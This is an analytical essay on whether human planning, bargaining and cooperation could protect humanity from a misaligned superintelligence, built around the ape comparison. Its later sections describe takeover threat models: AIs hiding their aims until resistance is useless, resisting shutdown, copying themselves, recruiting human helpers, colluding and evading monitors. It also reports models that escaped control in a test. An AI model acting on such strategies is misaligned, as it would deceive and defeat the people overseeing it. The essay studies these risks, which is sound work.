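# Can Human Planning, Bargaining and Cooperation Protect Us from Superintelligent AI?

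## The comparison with apes and the objection to it

Humans decide what happens to gorillas and chimpanzees. People draw the borders of reserves and choose which forests to log, and the apes have no say. The ape comparison argues that humans would be in the apes' position if there were a superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task, including strategy and persuasion. A common objection is that humans differ from apes in relevant ways, because they can foresee a threat, negotiate, form coalitions, pass laws and build defensive tools.

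The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as a mind that thinks far better than people do "in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Fitch's interview with him, *Letter from Utopia*). No AI system met that standard as of December 2026, but informed people now argue about how many years away it is. The columnist Dagomar Degroot (2026), in *Alignment Cuts Both Ways*, writes that a machine intelligence equal to or beyond any human's seemed unlikely or distant until recently and may now be imminent. Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX and Tesla, told *The Economist* in July 2026 that he expects AI to surpass the sum of human intelligence in about five years and humans to lose charge of events within ten. According to 虎嗅网's *马斯克预测AI五年内超越人类智能，十年后人类丧失主导权* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the interview, he explained the second forecast by saying that nobody can imagine chimpanzees running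 the planet.

Musk has a commercial interest in such forecasts and could be far wrong. The day after he recorded the interview, however, OpenAI revealed that some of its most advanced models had hacked a start-up and escaped human control during a security test, according to The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026). Those models were not superintelligent, so the incident doesn't test the ape comparison, but it does show that developers already sometimes lose control of weaker systems.

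### The argument in steps

Bostrom (2014) notes in *Superintelligence* that other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, but humans have cleverer brains. He argues that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that humanity's fate would depend on machines in the same way if machine brains came to surpass human brains. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, named this the gorilla problem in *Human Compatible* (2019). He defined it as whether humans can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" in a world with substantially more intelligent machines. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* quotes this definition.

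Written out, the reasoning has five steps:

1. Humans control what happens to gorillas and chimpanzees.
2. They have this control because of their mental superiority, since the apes are physically stronger.
3. A superintelligence would be mentally superior to humans.
4. Whoever has a large mental superiority over another party controls that party's fate.
5. So a superintelligence would control humanity's fate.

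Writers seldom state step 4 on its own. AI Impacts and *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* both move from human dominance over animals to human loss of control with only a "therefore" in place of that step, though *Ten arguments* adds "coordination abilities" to cognitive ones as a source of human dominance.

The conclusion is also weaker than people often make it. It is a claim about who decides, and gorillas still exist. Russell's own versions end in a problem and not a prediction: in Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, the reasoning is that intelligence gives humans power over other species, that humans will build systems with superhuman intelligence, and that they therefore face the problem of keeping power over those systems forever. (Alan Turing, whom Russell quotes, was blunter in 1951 and expected the machines to take control.)

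To conclude that a superintelligence in control would harm people, the argument must also assume that it is misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with what humans want. Russell thinks this can happen without malice or consciousness, if a highly competent machine pursues an objective that leaves out some of what people care about. He told the journalist Danny Fortson that apes have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow", but when Fortson pressed the parallel, Russell declined to infer that machines must treat humans as humans have treated apes. An AI with benign goals might control humanity's fate and treat people well. The dispute about human planning and bargaining is mostly about misaligned AI.

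### The disputed step

People who raise the objection, including Magnus Vinding, grant that the AI is smarter and can accept the first three steps. They deny step 4 because they think the weaker mind need not be helpless. Bostrom and Russell think it would be helpless against a superintelligence.

Brock (2026) objects to step 4 in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*. He argues that the gorilla comparison depicts helplessness without explaining how a machine's accomplishments would turn into power over people who oppose it. Russell himself defines power as "the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of the objectives and actions of others". By that definition, an AI has power over humans only if nothing they do can stop it. Humans have this power over gorillas because gorillas mount no serious opposition. Step 4 assumes that a superintelligence would have the same power over humans, which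 is the point in dispute.

Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, lists traits researchers have found distinctive in humans, which help explain why gorillas can't oppose us: language, a strong tendency to learn from one another, and cooperation within the group. These traits led to symbolic knowledge and to technology that each generation improves. Vinding calls both "zero-to-one" differences, because a species goes from no physics to physics only once, and later minds can only add to it. He also points out that most of the leap occurred between early and modern humans, whose brains had roughly similar potential, so culture accounts for much of what step 2 attributes to the individual brain. He therefore thinks humans could understand a superintelligence through physics, economics and game theory in a way that chimpanzees can't understand human politics.

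That seems right as far as it goes, but understanding an opponent in general terms is not enough to hold it off, as Vinding's own chess figures show. On the Elo scale, which predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings, the best human ever reached 2882, and estimates put the best possible machine at around 3600. Vinding stresses that this gap of some 700 points is small beside the 2,500 or so between a beginner and the champion. Yet a player rated 700 points below an opponent wins only about 1.5 percent of the time. Russell told CNN (2023) that building ever more capable misaligned systems amounts to setting up "a chess match between humanity and a machine". If the contest were like chess, Vinding's figures would support Russell.

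Whether humans could protect themselves from a superintelligent AI depends largely on how much the contest would differ from chess. Chess players start with equal pieces, can't recruit allies and have almost nothing to trade. Humans would start with nearly all the resources, including the factories, power stations and armies.

The evidence for step 4 as a general law is thin. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* notes that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but don't obviously dominate them. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* looks for further cases and finds that chimpanzees live alongside lions and leopards, are not infrequently killed by them, and show no sign of controlling the local ecosystem. That leaves humans as the only example of a more intelligent species dominating others. It would still be bad for humans to end up in the position of the other animals.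 Bostrom is worried about an advantage as large as the one that let humans invent the rifle, and chimpanzees never had that over leopards.

Objectors also can't assume that humans have culture and cooperation while the AI has only a better brain. In *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as his later book, Bostrom (2009) counts technology, science and complex social organization among the products of human brains. A better brain might produce more such organization. Russell also expects any general-purpose AI to have access to all the knowledge and skills of the human race, so it would not start from Vinding's zero. The objection needs the more modest claim that humans have enough culture and cooperation that an AI would lose a lot by overrunning them, even if it has more of both.

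Some critics reject the argument earlier, at step 3. The writer Kevin Kelly holds that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is therefore meaningless. Russell replies in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, but that this has done them little good. The example also shows why a definition of superintelligence should mention strategy and persuasion, since calculators are better than humans at arithmetic but have not gained control of anything as a result.

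### Five abilities and what each would have to achieve

Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* lists three ways humans avoid being overwhelmed by gorillas, elephants and tigers: technology, strength of numbers, and cunning. These correspond fairly closely to defensive tools, coalitions and foresight. They have worked extremely well, but against opponents that were stronger and less clever than humans. Negotiation and law have played no part in protecting humans from tigers.

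Foresight is the ability to recognize a danger before it arrives and act on it. Bostrom once asked an audience why chimpanzees had never flicked humanity's off switch, or why Neanderthals hadn't, though they had reason to. His answer was that humans anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligence would be much better at this. If he is right, humans can't count on having better foresight than a superintelligence, so they would have to act before one exists.

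Negotiation means reaching an agreement that both sides prefer to a fight. It requires leverage, which is the ability to withhold something the other side wants or to do it harm. According to the Chinese commentary on Musk's interview, chimpanzees survive on human kindness and have nothing to bargain with. To do better, humans would need something the AI wants and can't just take, and the agreement would have to last after the AI no longer needed it.

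A coalition is a group of people, firms or states acting together against a common danger. To protect against a superintelligence, it would have to include everyone able to build or shelter such an AI, or be strong enough to stop those outside the coalition. It would also have to hold together when the AI or a rival government offered a member a private deal.

Law here means binding, enforced rules. They would have to apply to developers before they finished the system, because a law constrains an AI only while someone can enforce it or the AI benefits from being subject to it. Defensive tools are technical means of detecting, containing or withstanding an AI. They include monitoring, secure computer systems, off switches and other AI systems under human control. These tools would have to keep working while a very capable opponent searched them for flaws.

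### Prevent, resist, obtain terms

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating three questions as one: whether humans could stop a misaligned superintelligence from being built, whether they could resist it once it exists, and whether they could still get tolerable terms from it if they couldn't defeat it.

The ape comparison is least useful for thinking about prevention, because apes did not build humans. According to the official description of Bostrom's book, "we have one advantage: we get to make the first move". *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes a caption about whether orangutans should have felt safe inventing humans, a choice they never had. Before a superintelligence exists, the opponents of prevention are the firms and governments that want to go ahead, and no superior mind is involved. That makes prevention easier in one way, but it also means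 that a failure would be an ordinary political failure. In Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), Russell proposes requiring companies to prove that a superintelligence is safe and benefits people before they build it, though he concedes that "safe" is much harder to define for AI than for an aeroplane.

The comparison with apes is strongest on the question of resistance. Many AI researchers have told Russell that "we can always just switch it off". He replies that a superintelligent machine would already have thought of that and taken steps against it, because it can't achieve its objective once it is off. He writes that people could no more switch it off than beat the Go program AlphaGo "just by putting stones on the right squares". This is a strong reply to anyone who plans to switch the system off after it has become powerful, but it has less force against precautions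 that people take while the system is still weak, which are as much prevention as resistance.

A party can lose every fight and still get terms from the winner. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* mentions that powerful countries arguably control weaker ones today without wiping them out, and that most colonized countries eventually regained independence. Gorillas in a reserve also have terms of a sort, but only for as long as humans choose to grant them, so it matters whether terms rest on leverage or on goodwill. Degroot argues that humanity should align itself with AI's needs as well as the reverse, which would give both parties something to negotiate. It is unclear whether such an agreement would bind the stronger party.

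The same ability can be worth a great deal for one of these purposes and little for another.

| Ability | To prevent it | To resist it | To obtain terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight | Recognize dangerous systems before anyone completes them | Prepare defences in advance | Build up leverage before the AI is strong |
| Negotiation | Reach agreements among states and firms not to build | Little direct use, except to keep allies together | The main instrument |
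| Coalitions | Bring in every capable developer | Pool resources and withstand separate offers | Keep the AI from dealing with members one at a time |
| Law | Ban or license development | Weak unless someone can enforce it on the AI | Useful if the AI gains from contracts and property |
| Defensive tools | Detect secret projects | The main instrument | Raise the cost of attacking humans |

An answer to one question doesn't settle the others. Someone can think that resisting a superintelligent AI is hopeless but that preventing its construction is quite feasible, which is a reason to put all the effort into prevention. Someone can also expect prevention to fail and still consistently think that humans will have something to trade. But the existence of treaties and parliaments doesn't prove that humans would win a fight, nor does the hopelessness of a fight prove that nobody can stop the AI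 from being built.

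## The case that human planning and cooperation break the comparison

People who think the ape comparison fails argue that humans came to dominate other animals mainly through accumulated knowledge and large-scale cooperation, and only in small part by outwitting them. They add that apes lack these advantages almost entirely, whereas humans would still have them when a superintelligence appeared. They rarely claim that humans would outwit it. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of how speakers reason about AI risk, sums up the view they reject, which is that humans "cannot control, negotiate with, or contest" a far more capable AI.

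### Knowledge and institutions outside the brain

History gives this a good deal of support. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman estimate that the scientific revolution led to a 10,000-fold increase in economic output and a trillion-fold increase in the distances people can measure in space. Human brains did not improve in that time. They argue that Newton got further than Archimedes because he had more predecessors to build on.

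Culture can also disappear while brains stay the same. A reply to *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* draws on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*, which discusses isolated peoples who lost the ability to make complex things such as boats after their populations fell below a critical size. Henrich also describes European explorers who died in places where hunter-gatherers knew how to survive.

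An AI acquires this culture by learning from what people have already written. The same commenter doubts that anyone could have got much out of a large language model in 1950, even with the necessary computers and code, because there was no internet to train it on. This dependence does little to make humans safe, because an AI can use knowledge it learned from people as well as knowledge it discovered itself. But institutions are harder to copy than texts, and an AI doesn't come to own a bank by training on every book about banking.

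In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly split "intelligence" into capability and power (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Capability is roughly what a system can do when given a task, and power is what it can bring about in the world. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish explains that people who worry about superintelligence think more capability leads more or less inevitably to more power, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think this depends on institutions, incentives and regulation. Kapoor also said in an interview for the Carnegie Endowment that even capable systems need human and institutional choices before they have real-world power.

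Narayanan and Kapoor predict that people and organizations will keep control, and that controlling AI will make up a growing share of people's work. However, they don't claim that humans could hold off a superintelligence. They call the concept "incoherent as usually conceptualized", limit their discussion to AI far more advanced than that of 2025, and say they don't know what comes afterwards. So their essay gives reasons to think the contest is distant, but few to think humans would win it. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi are more dismissive in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), where they trace the debate to 1990s science fiction and call it a scandal that the dream is still alive. That origin may explain why people believe in superintelligence, but it isn't evidence that nobody can build it.

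Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take the technology more seriously. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organizational change will limit how fast society changes. One of their examples is medicine, where AI may well find drugs faster but clinical trials will still take years. They consider institutions important for stability but in need of serious reform.

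A bottleneck of this kind would hinder a misaligned AI less than it hinders a drug company. The company waits for the trial because it wants permission to sell. An AI that wanted to do harm wouldn't need permission, though the need for laboratories, materials and someone to do the physical work would still hinder it. dkalish also expects profit and the race between the United States and China to push people past some of the obstacles, which would remove some of their own protection. Kapoor and colleagues want a broad range of defences centred on resilience, rather than bottlenecks alone.

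### Long-range plans against people with AI tools

Barak and Edelman make the most detailed argument that a superior planner would not automatically win. They assume that someone will build an AI far better than any human across many fields, and that an AI could carry out strategies lasting years. But they point out that the humans it faced would have AI tools of their own. They compare two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other made up entirely of AI.

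Barak and Edelman's argument depends on a distinction between short-term and long-term goals. A goal is short-term if people can judge the product on its own merits, as with a bridge design or a program that has to pass tests. Raising a company's value over a decade and taking over the world are long-term goals, and nobody can confidently assess a strategy for them until someone has carried it out. They argue that humans would lose control only if AIs with long-term goals were the only powerful AIs in several key domains, and not merely if one existed, because only then would people who restrict themselves to short-term AI fall badly behind.

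Barak and Edelman doubt this mainly because better thinking helps less the further ahead one plans. Sophisticated weather models do much better than simple ones a few days ahead, but their advantage shrinks over longer periods until a rule of thumb does about as well. They expect the same pattern in business and politics, which involve many people who are hard to predict. If events become unpredictable after a year, an AI that can work out a ten-year plan gains little from planning the last nine.

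As evidence, Barak and Edelman cite a study by Dal Bó and colleagues of Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored only 0.85 above, though they earned three times as much as the doctors, and members of parliament about 0.7. Barak and Edelman argue that if leadership depended mostly on processing information quickly, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent, or about three standard deviations above the mean.

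It is hard to draw conclusions about superintelligence from these numbers. They reflect how firms and voters choose leaders, which depends on ambition and connections as well as ability, and they cover only the human range. Cognitive tests also don't measure persuasion, and a superintelligence would by definition be far better at that than people. Barak and Edelman are sceptical about superhuman persuasion too, and mention how hard it is to talk a dog out of a bone, but owners decide where their dogs live even though the dogs often keep the bone.

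Chess is also a problem for the argument. According to a footnote in the essay, teams of a human and a chess engine consistently beat engines alone during the 1990s and 2000s. There seem to have been no major tournaments for such teams since the program AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the human would now contribute nothing. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, replies in effect that most tasks aren't like chess. Chess players are limited by computation, which a machine can do more of, whereas medical researchers are limited by knowledge, and more calculation can't fully replace finding out what a drug does to patients. This is plausible for medicine, but it is less clear which kind of limit matters in a struggle for control of computer networks.

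A reader commenting on Barak and Edelman's essay objects that an AI has to find only one long-range strategy that gives it a large advantage, while the essay is about such strategies in general. The AI might not even need a long-range strategy. Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass current human performance in hacking, software and marketing, and a system could gain a lot of power through a series of short steps: break into a network, copy itself, earn money, buy more computers. The AI can check the result of each step, and it only has to judge that more resources will probably be useful, not forecast the world in ten years.

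The essay is also four years old. Barak and Edelman wrote that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the results of its actions, had achieved very limited success outside games and similarly simple settings. This is out of date, because developers now use it to train agents that carry out long software tasks. Their expectation about where AI would be strongest has held up better. Kapoor and colleagues see rapid progress on tasks whose results are easy to verify and a "growing chasm" between these and open-ended tasks. When they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. But this gap exists in the systems of 2026, and a system would have to close it to count as superintelligent.

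### A threat to nearly everyone

Another argument for the objection is that a visible AI threat would unite people. In a civil war, each side has supporters who expect to gain from its victory, but a takeover by a misaligned AI would be bad for virtually everyone in every country, so they would have a shared reason to resist it. People can also move quickly from complaining to fighting once they see that others will join them, as in revolutions. Gorillas can't warn gorillas in the next valley or agree with them on a response.

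A united humanity might also deter an AI that it could not outthink, for example by committing to cut the power to data centres at the first sign of a takeover. In a reply to *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, one commenter uses the game of Chicken to argue that "stupid can beat smart". Two drivers head towards each other, and the one who swerves loses face, but if neither swerves, they crash. A driver who visibly commits to going straight beats a rational opponent, whose best response is then to swerve. Biologists know the same game as Hawk-Dove, which John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973 to explain why animals often settle contests with little fighting, as when a stag yields to a rival.

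This works only if the AI knows about the commitment, believes it, can't disable it and would lose from the crash. The AI can also commit first. Most people will unite only against a takeover they recognize, so a capable AI has a strong reason to seem helpful until resistance is useless. Even if the danger is obvious, rival states and firms may fail to act together. The argument does show that humans would have a common interest and, unlike apes, the means to discuss it.

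### What apes can do

Much of the objection depends on the claim that apes have almost none of these abilities. If humans went from almost none to some, a further increase might matter less. Vinding carefully limits the claim to symbolic language and cumulative technology, and he grants that other animals use tools and even shape primitive ones. The looser claim that apes can't plan, cooperate or resist human threats is false.

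Apes sometimes defeat human traps. In July 2012 a tracker from the Karisoke Research Center in Rwanda went to disarm a poacher's snare, a noose tied to a bent branch. According to *National Geographic*, a silverback grunted at him to keep away, and two gorillas about four years old ran up. One jumped on the branch and broke it while the other freed the noose. Joined by a third young gorilla, they then destroyed a second snare that the tracker had not noticed. A snare had killed a young gorilla from their group days before.

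This is one episode, but researchers have observed chimpanzees more systematically at Bossou in Guinea. *Deactivation of snares by wild chimpanzees* (Gaku Ohashi and Tetsuro Matsuzawa, 2011) reports six occasions on which chimpanzees tried to break snares, two of them successful. Five males of various ages took part. Snare injuries are rare in this group, although it lives very close to villages and snares are common in the area. Ohashi and Matsuzawa think that snare-breaking is part of the reason and that group members have learned it from one another. But nothing the chimpanzees did stopped people from setting snares.

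Apes can also prepare for a future need. In *Apes Save Tools for Future Use*, Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call (2006) trained five bonobos and five orangutans to use a tool to get a reward from an apparatus. They then blocked the apparatus and let each ape choose from two suitable tools and six unsuitable ones. The ape had to leave the room for an hour, and the experimenters removed any tools it left behind. It could get the reward afterwards only if it had taken a suitable tool and brought it back. The apes did this more often than in control conditions, and a second experiment extended the delay to 14 hours. Critics suggested that the training had made the tools attractive in themselves. Even if the apes were planning, it was for a task they already knew, which is much easier than foreseeing a danger nobody has met before.

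Chimpanzee cooperation is more impressive, and sometimes lethal. Over ten years at Ngogo in Uganda, researchers saw chimpanzees from one large community kill or fatally wound 18 members of other groups, and inferred three more cases. The community then moved into land where many of the attacks had taken place, expanding its territory by about 22 percent (Mitani, Watts and Amsler, *Lethal intergroup aggression leads to territorial expansion in wild chimpanzees*, 2010). Captive chimpanzees also choose allies sensibly. In experiments, they let a partner into the room only when a task needed two, and they preferred whichever partner had worked better with them the day before (Melis, Hare and Tomasello, *Chimpanzees Recruit the Best Collaborators*, 2006). But all of these coalitions were within one community, and nobody has seen neighbouring communities make peace in order to drive out loggers.

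The evidence on bargaining is more mixed. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a reward, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. People often refuse offers below about a fifth of the total. Keith Jensen, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello tested 11 chimpanzees in *Chimpanzees Are Rational Maximizers in an Ultimatum Game* (2007). The proposer chose between two trays, each with ten raisins divided between the two players. One tray always gave the proposer eight and the responder two, while the other gave the responder eight, five, two or none, depending on the trial. Proposers mostly chose selfishly, and responders accepted almost any offer above zero.

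Darby Proctor and colleagues (2013) got a different result in *Chimpanzees play the ultimatum game*. They tested six chimpanzees and 20 children with tokens that stood for an equal or a selfish split. When the chooser needed the partner's cooperation to exchange the token, both species chose the equal split more often. No responder refused an offer, however, so the experiment doesn't show that chimpanzees will give up food to punish unfairness. A party that accepts any offer above zero can't use the threat of refusal as leverage to get more.

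### A difference of kind or of degree

These studies suggest that apes and humans differ in degree in planning, forming coalitions and resisting threats. Language and cumulative technology come closer to a difference in kind, though the line isn't perfectly sharp. Chimpanzees do teach one another a little, as *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* acknowledges, but they have no written treaties and no tools that ten generations have improved.

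The objection is weak to the extent that humans and apes differ only in degree. Apes have some foresight and some ability to cooperate, yet humans still decide their fate, so having some of an ability doesn't protect against an opponent with far more of it. The young gorillas in Rwanda understood the snare and dealt with it competently, but they could do nothing about poaching. Humans might similarly stop particular hostile acts by an AI without affecting their cause.

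If humans differ from apes in kind, they aren't in the apes' position, because they can describe a danger that doesn't exist yet and agree on rules about it. This ability helps most with prevention. It doesn't show that humans could resist a superintelligence, because both sides would then have language and technology, and the outcome would depend on how advanced each side's were. Human societies have conquered others that also had laws, diplomacy and long-range plans. So besides pointing to what apes lack, the objection needs a reason to think that an AI's advantage over humans would be limited.

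### Whether a second threshold lies above humans

The main argument that the comparison fails is that there was only one great threshold and humans have already crossed it. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* infers a threshold from the fact that smarter animals don't generally dominate less smart ones. Humans do dominate and chimpanzees don't, so dominance may depend on crossing a qualitative threshold. There might be another one between humans and future AI. The author calls this "a genuinely open question" and has seen no reason to be, say, 90 percent confident that there is one.

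Barak and Edelman use an analogy from computer science to argue that there may be no second divide. Very simple computing systems can solve only certain kinds of problem, but systems above a certain level of complexity are universal, which means they can compute anything that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. Beyond that level, the limit depends mainly on the resources of the whole system, not the sophistication of each part. Barak and Edelman suggest that humanity went through a similar transition, and that language, printing and the internet then let large numbers of people combine their efforts. An AI takeover would require a second such transition, which they doubt will happen.

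Vinding's claim that humans could understand a superintelligence in general terms draws on the economist Robin Hanson and the writer Ramez Naam. Hanson rejects the idea that future machines will be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish, because goldfish "seem incapable of any abstract comprehension". Naam considers an extreme case, a computer built around a star to use all of its energy, and says he can describe the limits of its computing power with physics and some of the competition inside it with game theory.

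I find no fault in the mathematics of universality, but it leaves out speed. A clerk with enough paper and pencils could in principle carry out every step of a modern chess program, but would run out of time long before the first move. Two parties that could eventually work out the same things can still differ greatly in how much they can work out this week. Resources set the limit after the threshold, which is not reassuring, because an AI can add processors much faster than humans can raise and educate children. Vinding calls later advances "merely quantitative" compared with the original leap to cumulative technology, but an advance that is quantitative in this sense can still decide a conflict, as when armies with machine guns defeated armies with muskets.

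Several commenters on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* suggest what a second divide might consist of. Training a human expert takes 20 to 30 years, while an AI might copy itself in seconds or minutes. One system could be an expert in every field at once, and it wouldn't lose its expertise to old age. Another commenter thinks there are only two states, accumulating culture or not accumulating it, so AI can differ from humans only in speed. But speed might be enough. One commenter imagines waking up for one day a month while everyone else carries on as normal, and expects to be completely overwhelmed after a few such days. The thread's author accepts that AI would probably be much better at storing and passing on knowledge, but doesn't see why this should matter as much as being able to do it at all.

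Copies of one AI might also cooperate better than people do, since they could exchange information quickly and might share the same goals. This is uncertain, because different AIs could have different goals, and an AI that reads another's code still has to verify that this code governs the other's behaviour. But if AIs did cooperate better than people, cooperation would not be the human advantage that the objection assumes.

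One commenter quotes David Chapman's book *Better without AI*, which points out that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. Chapman takes this as evidence that innate intelligence doesn't automatically bring power, and he seems to be right. This history also means that an observer 100,000 years ago would have had great difficulty seeing that a threshold was near, even with humans there to study. Nobody can point to a second threshold now, but for the same reason, that is only weak evidence that there isn't one.

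Vinding also concludes that if power grows out of a whole culture rather than one improved brain, a single AI project is unlikely to leap ahead of everyone else, and people should have time to react. He notes that computers took more than four decades, and about a million times more computing power, to go from beating chess novices to beating the world champion. A slow and widespread transition would give human institutions a much better chance. But humans had a long head start over chimpanzees in which little seemed to happen, and an AI would start with the knowledge that humans wrote down during that time. The 90 percent confidence that the thread's author asks for is also a high bar for a decision about safety. Someone who thought a second divide was only 20 percent likely would still have good reason not to rely on being able to resist a superintelligence once it existed.

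## The case that these abilities fail against a much smarter opponent

People who defend the ape comparison don't deny that humans can plan, cooperate and pass laws. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that humanity would lose to a misaligned superintelligence anyway. They compare humanity to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army, as Kraus reports in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025). Such a regiment has officers, plans, allies and military law, but these wouldn't help it much against aircraft.

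Part of the AI's advantage would be speed, since computer chips switch far faster than neurons fire and a machine could in principle think thousands of times faster than a person. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect a superintelligence to use science that humans haven't discovered yet. The cavalry comparison is mainly about this, because the soldiers of 1825 couldn't have prepared for weapons whose principles nobody knew.

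Big Think's *We Need to Create a Skynet that Shares Our Goals* compares humans facing a superintelligent AI to gorillas facing humans. It argues that gorillas could save their species only by ganging up against humans, which they can't do. It adds that humans never conspired against gorillas, but simply don't care about them enough. It concludes that people should focus on giving AI goals compatible with human goals. But humans, unlike gorillas, can gang up, so a defender of the comparison has to explain why that would fail.

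### Concealment and anticipation

People can't plan against a threat they don't notice. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people couldn't just pull the plug, because a smart AI would escape before anyone knew there was a problem. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described how AIs might hide their aims in a 2022 Cold Takes essay, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He compared misaligned AIs to a population before a revolution, whose members mostly avoid isolated, doomed attacks until they see a chance to win together. In the meantime, the AIs would do their jobs well, and people would reward them with more computers and responsibility. They might also make a company's servers appear busy with profitable work while using them for their own purposes.

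Karnofsky expected some AIs to get caught stealing or lying, but not so often that the world would stop using AI. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that AIs already try to escape in the lab but definitely aren't close to succeeding. So at least some systems reveal bad behaviour before they are good at hiding it. Kraus thinks people could exploit this by having cheap language models continuously review an advanced AI's memories, outputs and emails. Whether that works depends on how early an AI learns to deceive its monitors and whether anyone acts on what the monitors find.

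Even a well-prepared defence may fail if the opponent expected it. A review of the book in The Spectator raises the objection that an AI that needed to trick, bribe or frighten people would be showing its vulnerability, since they could still switch it off. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that it could copy itself everywhere, or email a laboratory with payment and instructions for making a plague that only it could cure. People who planned for one of these moves would still have to deal with the others, and the AI would choose among them knowing what people had planned for.

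### Allies, copies and trade

A war between humans and machines suggests two armies and a front line. Karnofsky thought there might be nothing of the kind, because AIs would recruit people. Some would cooperate because of threats or blackmail, and others because the AIs promised, perhaps sincerely, to treat them better after taking charge. These allies could rent servers and buy land for what he called an "AI headquarters". Since it would officially be human property, the authorities would have trouble seeing that anything was wrong. (Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, cites the Spanish conquistadors as a precedent for winning with local allies.)

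The helpers needn't know what they are helping with. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that can talk only to one person, Alice, who is to build the new technology it invents. Alice must do many things she doesn't fully understand, so she in effect becomes the AI's arms and legs. An AI that couldn't communicate with anyone would be safe but useless. They add that the question is now rather quaint, because developers routinely connect their AIs to the internet.

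An AI takeover might not unite nearly everyone against it. Karnofsky pointed out that people might see AIs at a headquarters seeking autonomy and gathering resources, and still disagree about how serious the threat was. If the headquarters had enough weapons and human allies, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. A coalition against the AIs would also be hard to form if some of its members considered them business partners.

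The AI's side might have fewer such problems. An AI population could grow as much in minutes as a human population does in centuries, according to *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?*, another page of the supplement. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that two AIs could inspect each other's minds to check for honesty, or jointly build a third that both trust. Humans couldn't join such a deal, because they couldn't tell a trustworthy design from one built to cheat them.

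This is the most speculative of the mechanisms. Engineers can't read a model's intentions from its hundreds of billions of numbers, and it is not obvious that another AI could, though a superintelligence would by definition be much better at it than engineers. Kraus also notes that there could be billions of highly competent AI agents by the time a superintelligence exists, and that they might not need to be perfectly aligned to prevent widespread collusion. A conspiracy with a billion potential members would be at serious risk of failing if even a small fraction of them reported it.

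The last mechanism is bargaining, but Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that humans would have anything a superintelligence needed to buy. Two AIs could agree to respect each other's property without agreeing that most of the Earth belongs to humans, who could do little to defend it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that robbing humans wouldn't give an AI a reputation as a thief among other AIs, just as nobody considers a farmer a thief for taking eggs from a hen.

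Trade can benefit both sides even if one is better at producing everything, a result economists call comparative advantage. Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) that this doesn't guarantee human survival, because the result assumes that both sides continue to exist. People sent horses to glue factories when the horses' work was no longer worth the cost of their hay. Similarly, an AI might gain more from using Earth's sunlight directly than from leaving it to humans and trading with them.

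An AI would need far more intelligence to anticipate every defence than to copy itself, which takes almost none beyond what the first copy has. It also wouldn't need all five mechanisms. If it concealed its aims well enough, it would never have to face a coalition, and if humans had nothing to offer it, good negotiators couldn't help them, even with full warning.

### Winning by numbers

Karnofsky argued that humanity could lose to AIs that are no smarter than people. He asked readers to imagine a large and fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down Earth's civilization using only the internet. He thought people would be right to worry about such an attack.

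Karnofsky based his estimate of how large the population could be on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra about the computing power that advanced AI would require. He assumed that around 2036 a developer would train a system able to do anything a person can do when working remotely. He estimated that training it would take 10^30 operations and running it would take 10^14 operations per second. Dividing the first number by the second gives 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, of work. The computing power used to train the system could therefore run some 300 million copies of it for a year each. That is over 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and between 5 and 10 percent of the world's working-age population.

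The result isn't very sensitive to the exact figures. Cotra's central estimate of the computing power needed to run each copy was about ten times higher, but the same training budget would still allow some 30 million copies. The copies could also earn money to rent more computers and research how to run more copies on each computer, so Karnofsky thought their number could quickly reach billions.

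These were projections from 2022, but large-scale copying soon became routine. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that around 200,000 instances of OpenAI's GPT-5 were running at any given time in August 2025. They add that such instances don't all work together.

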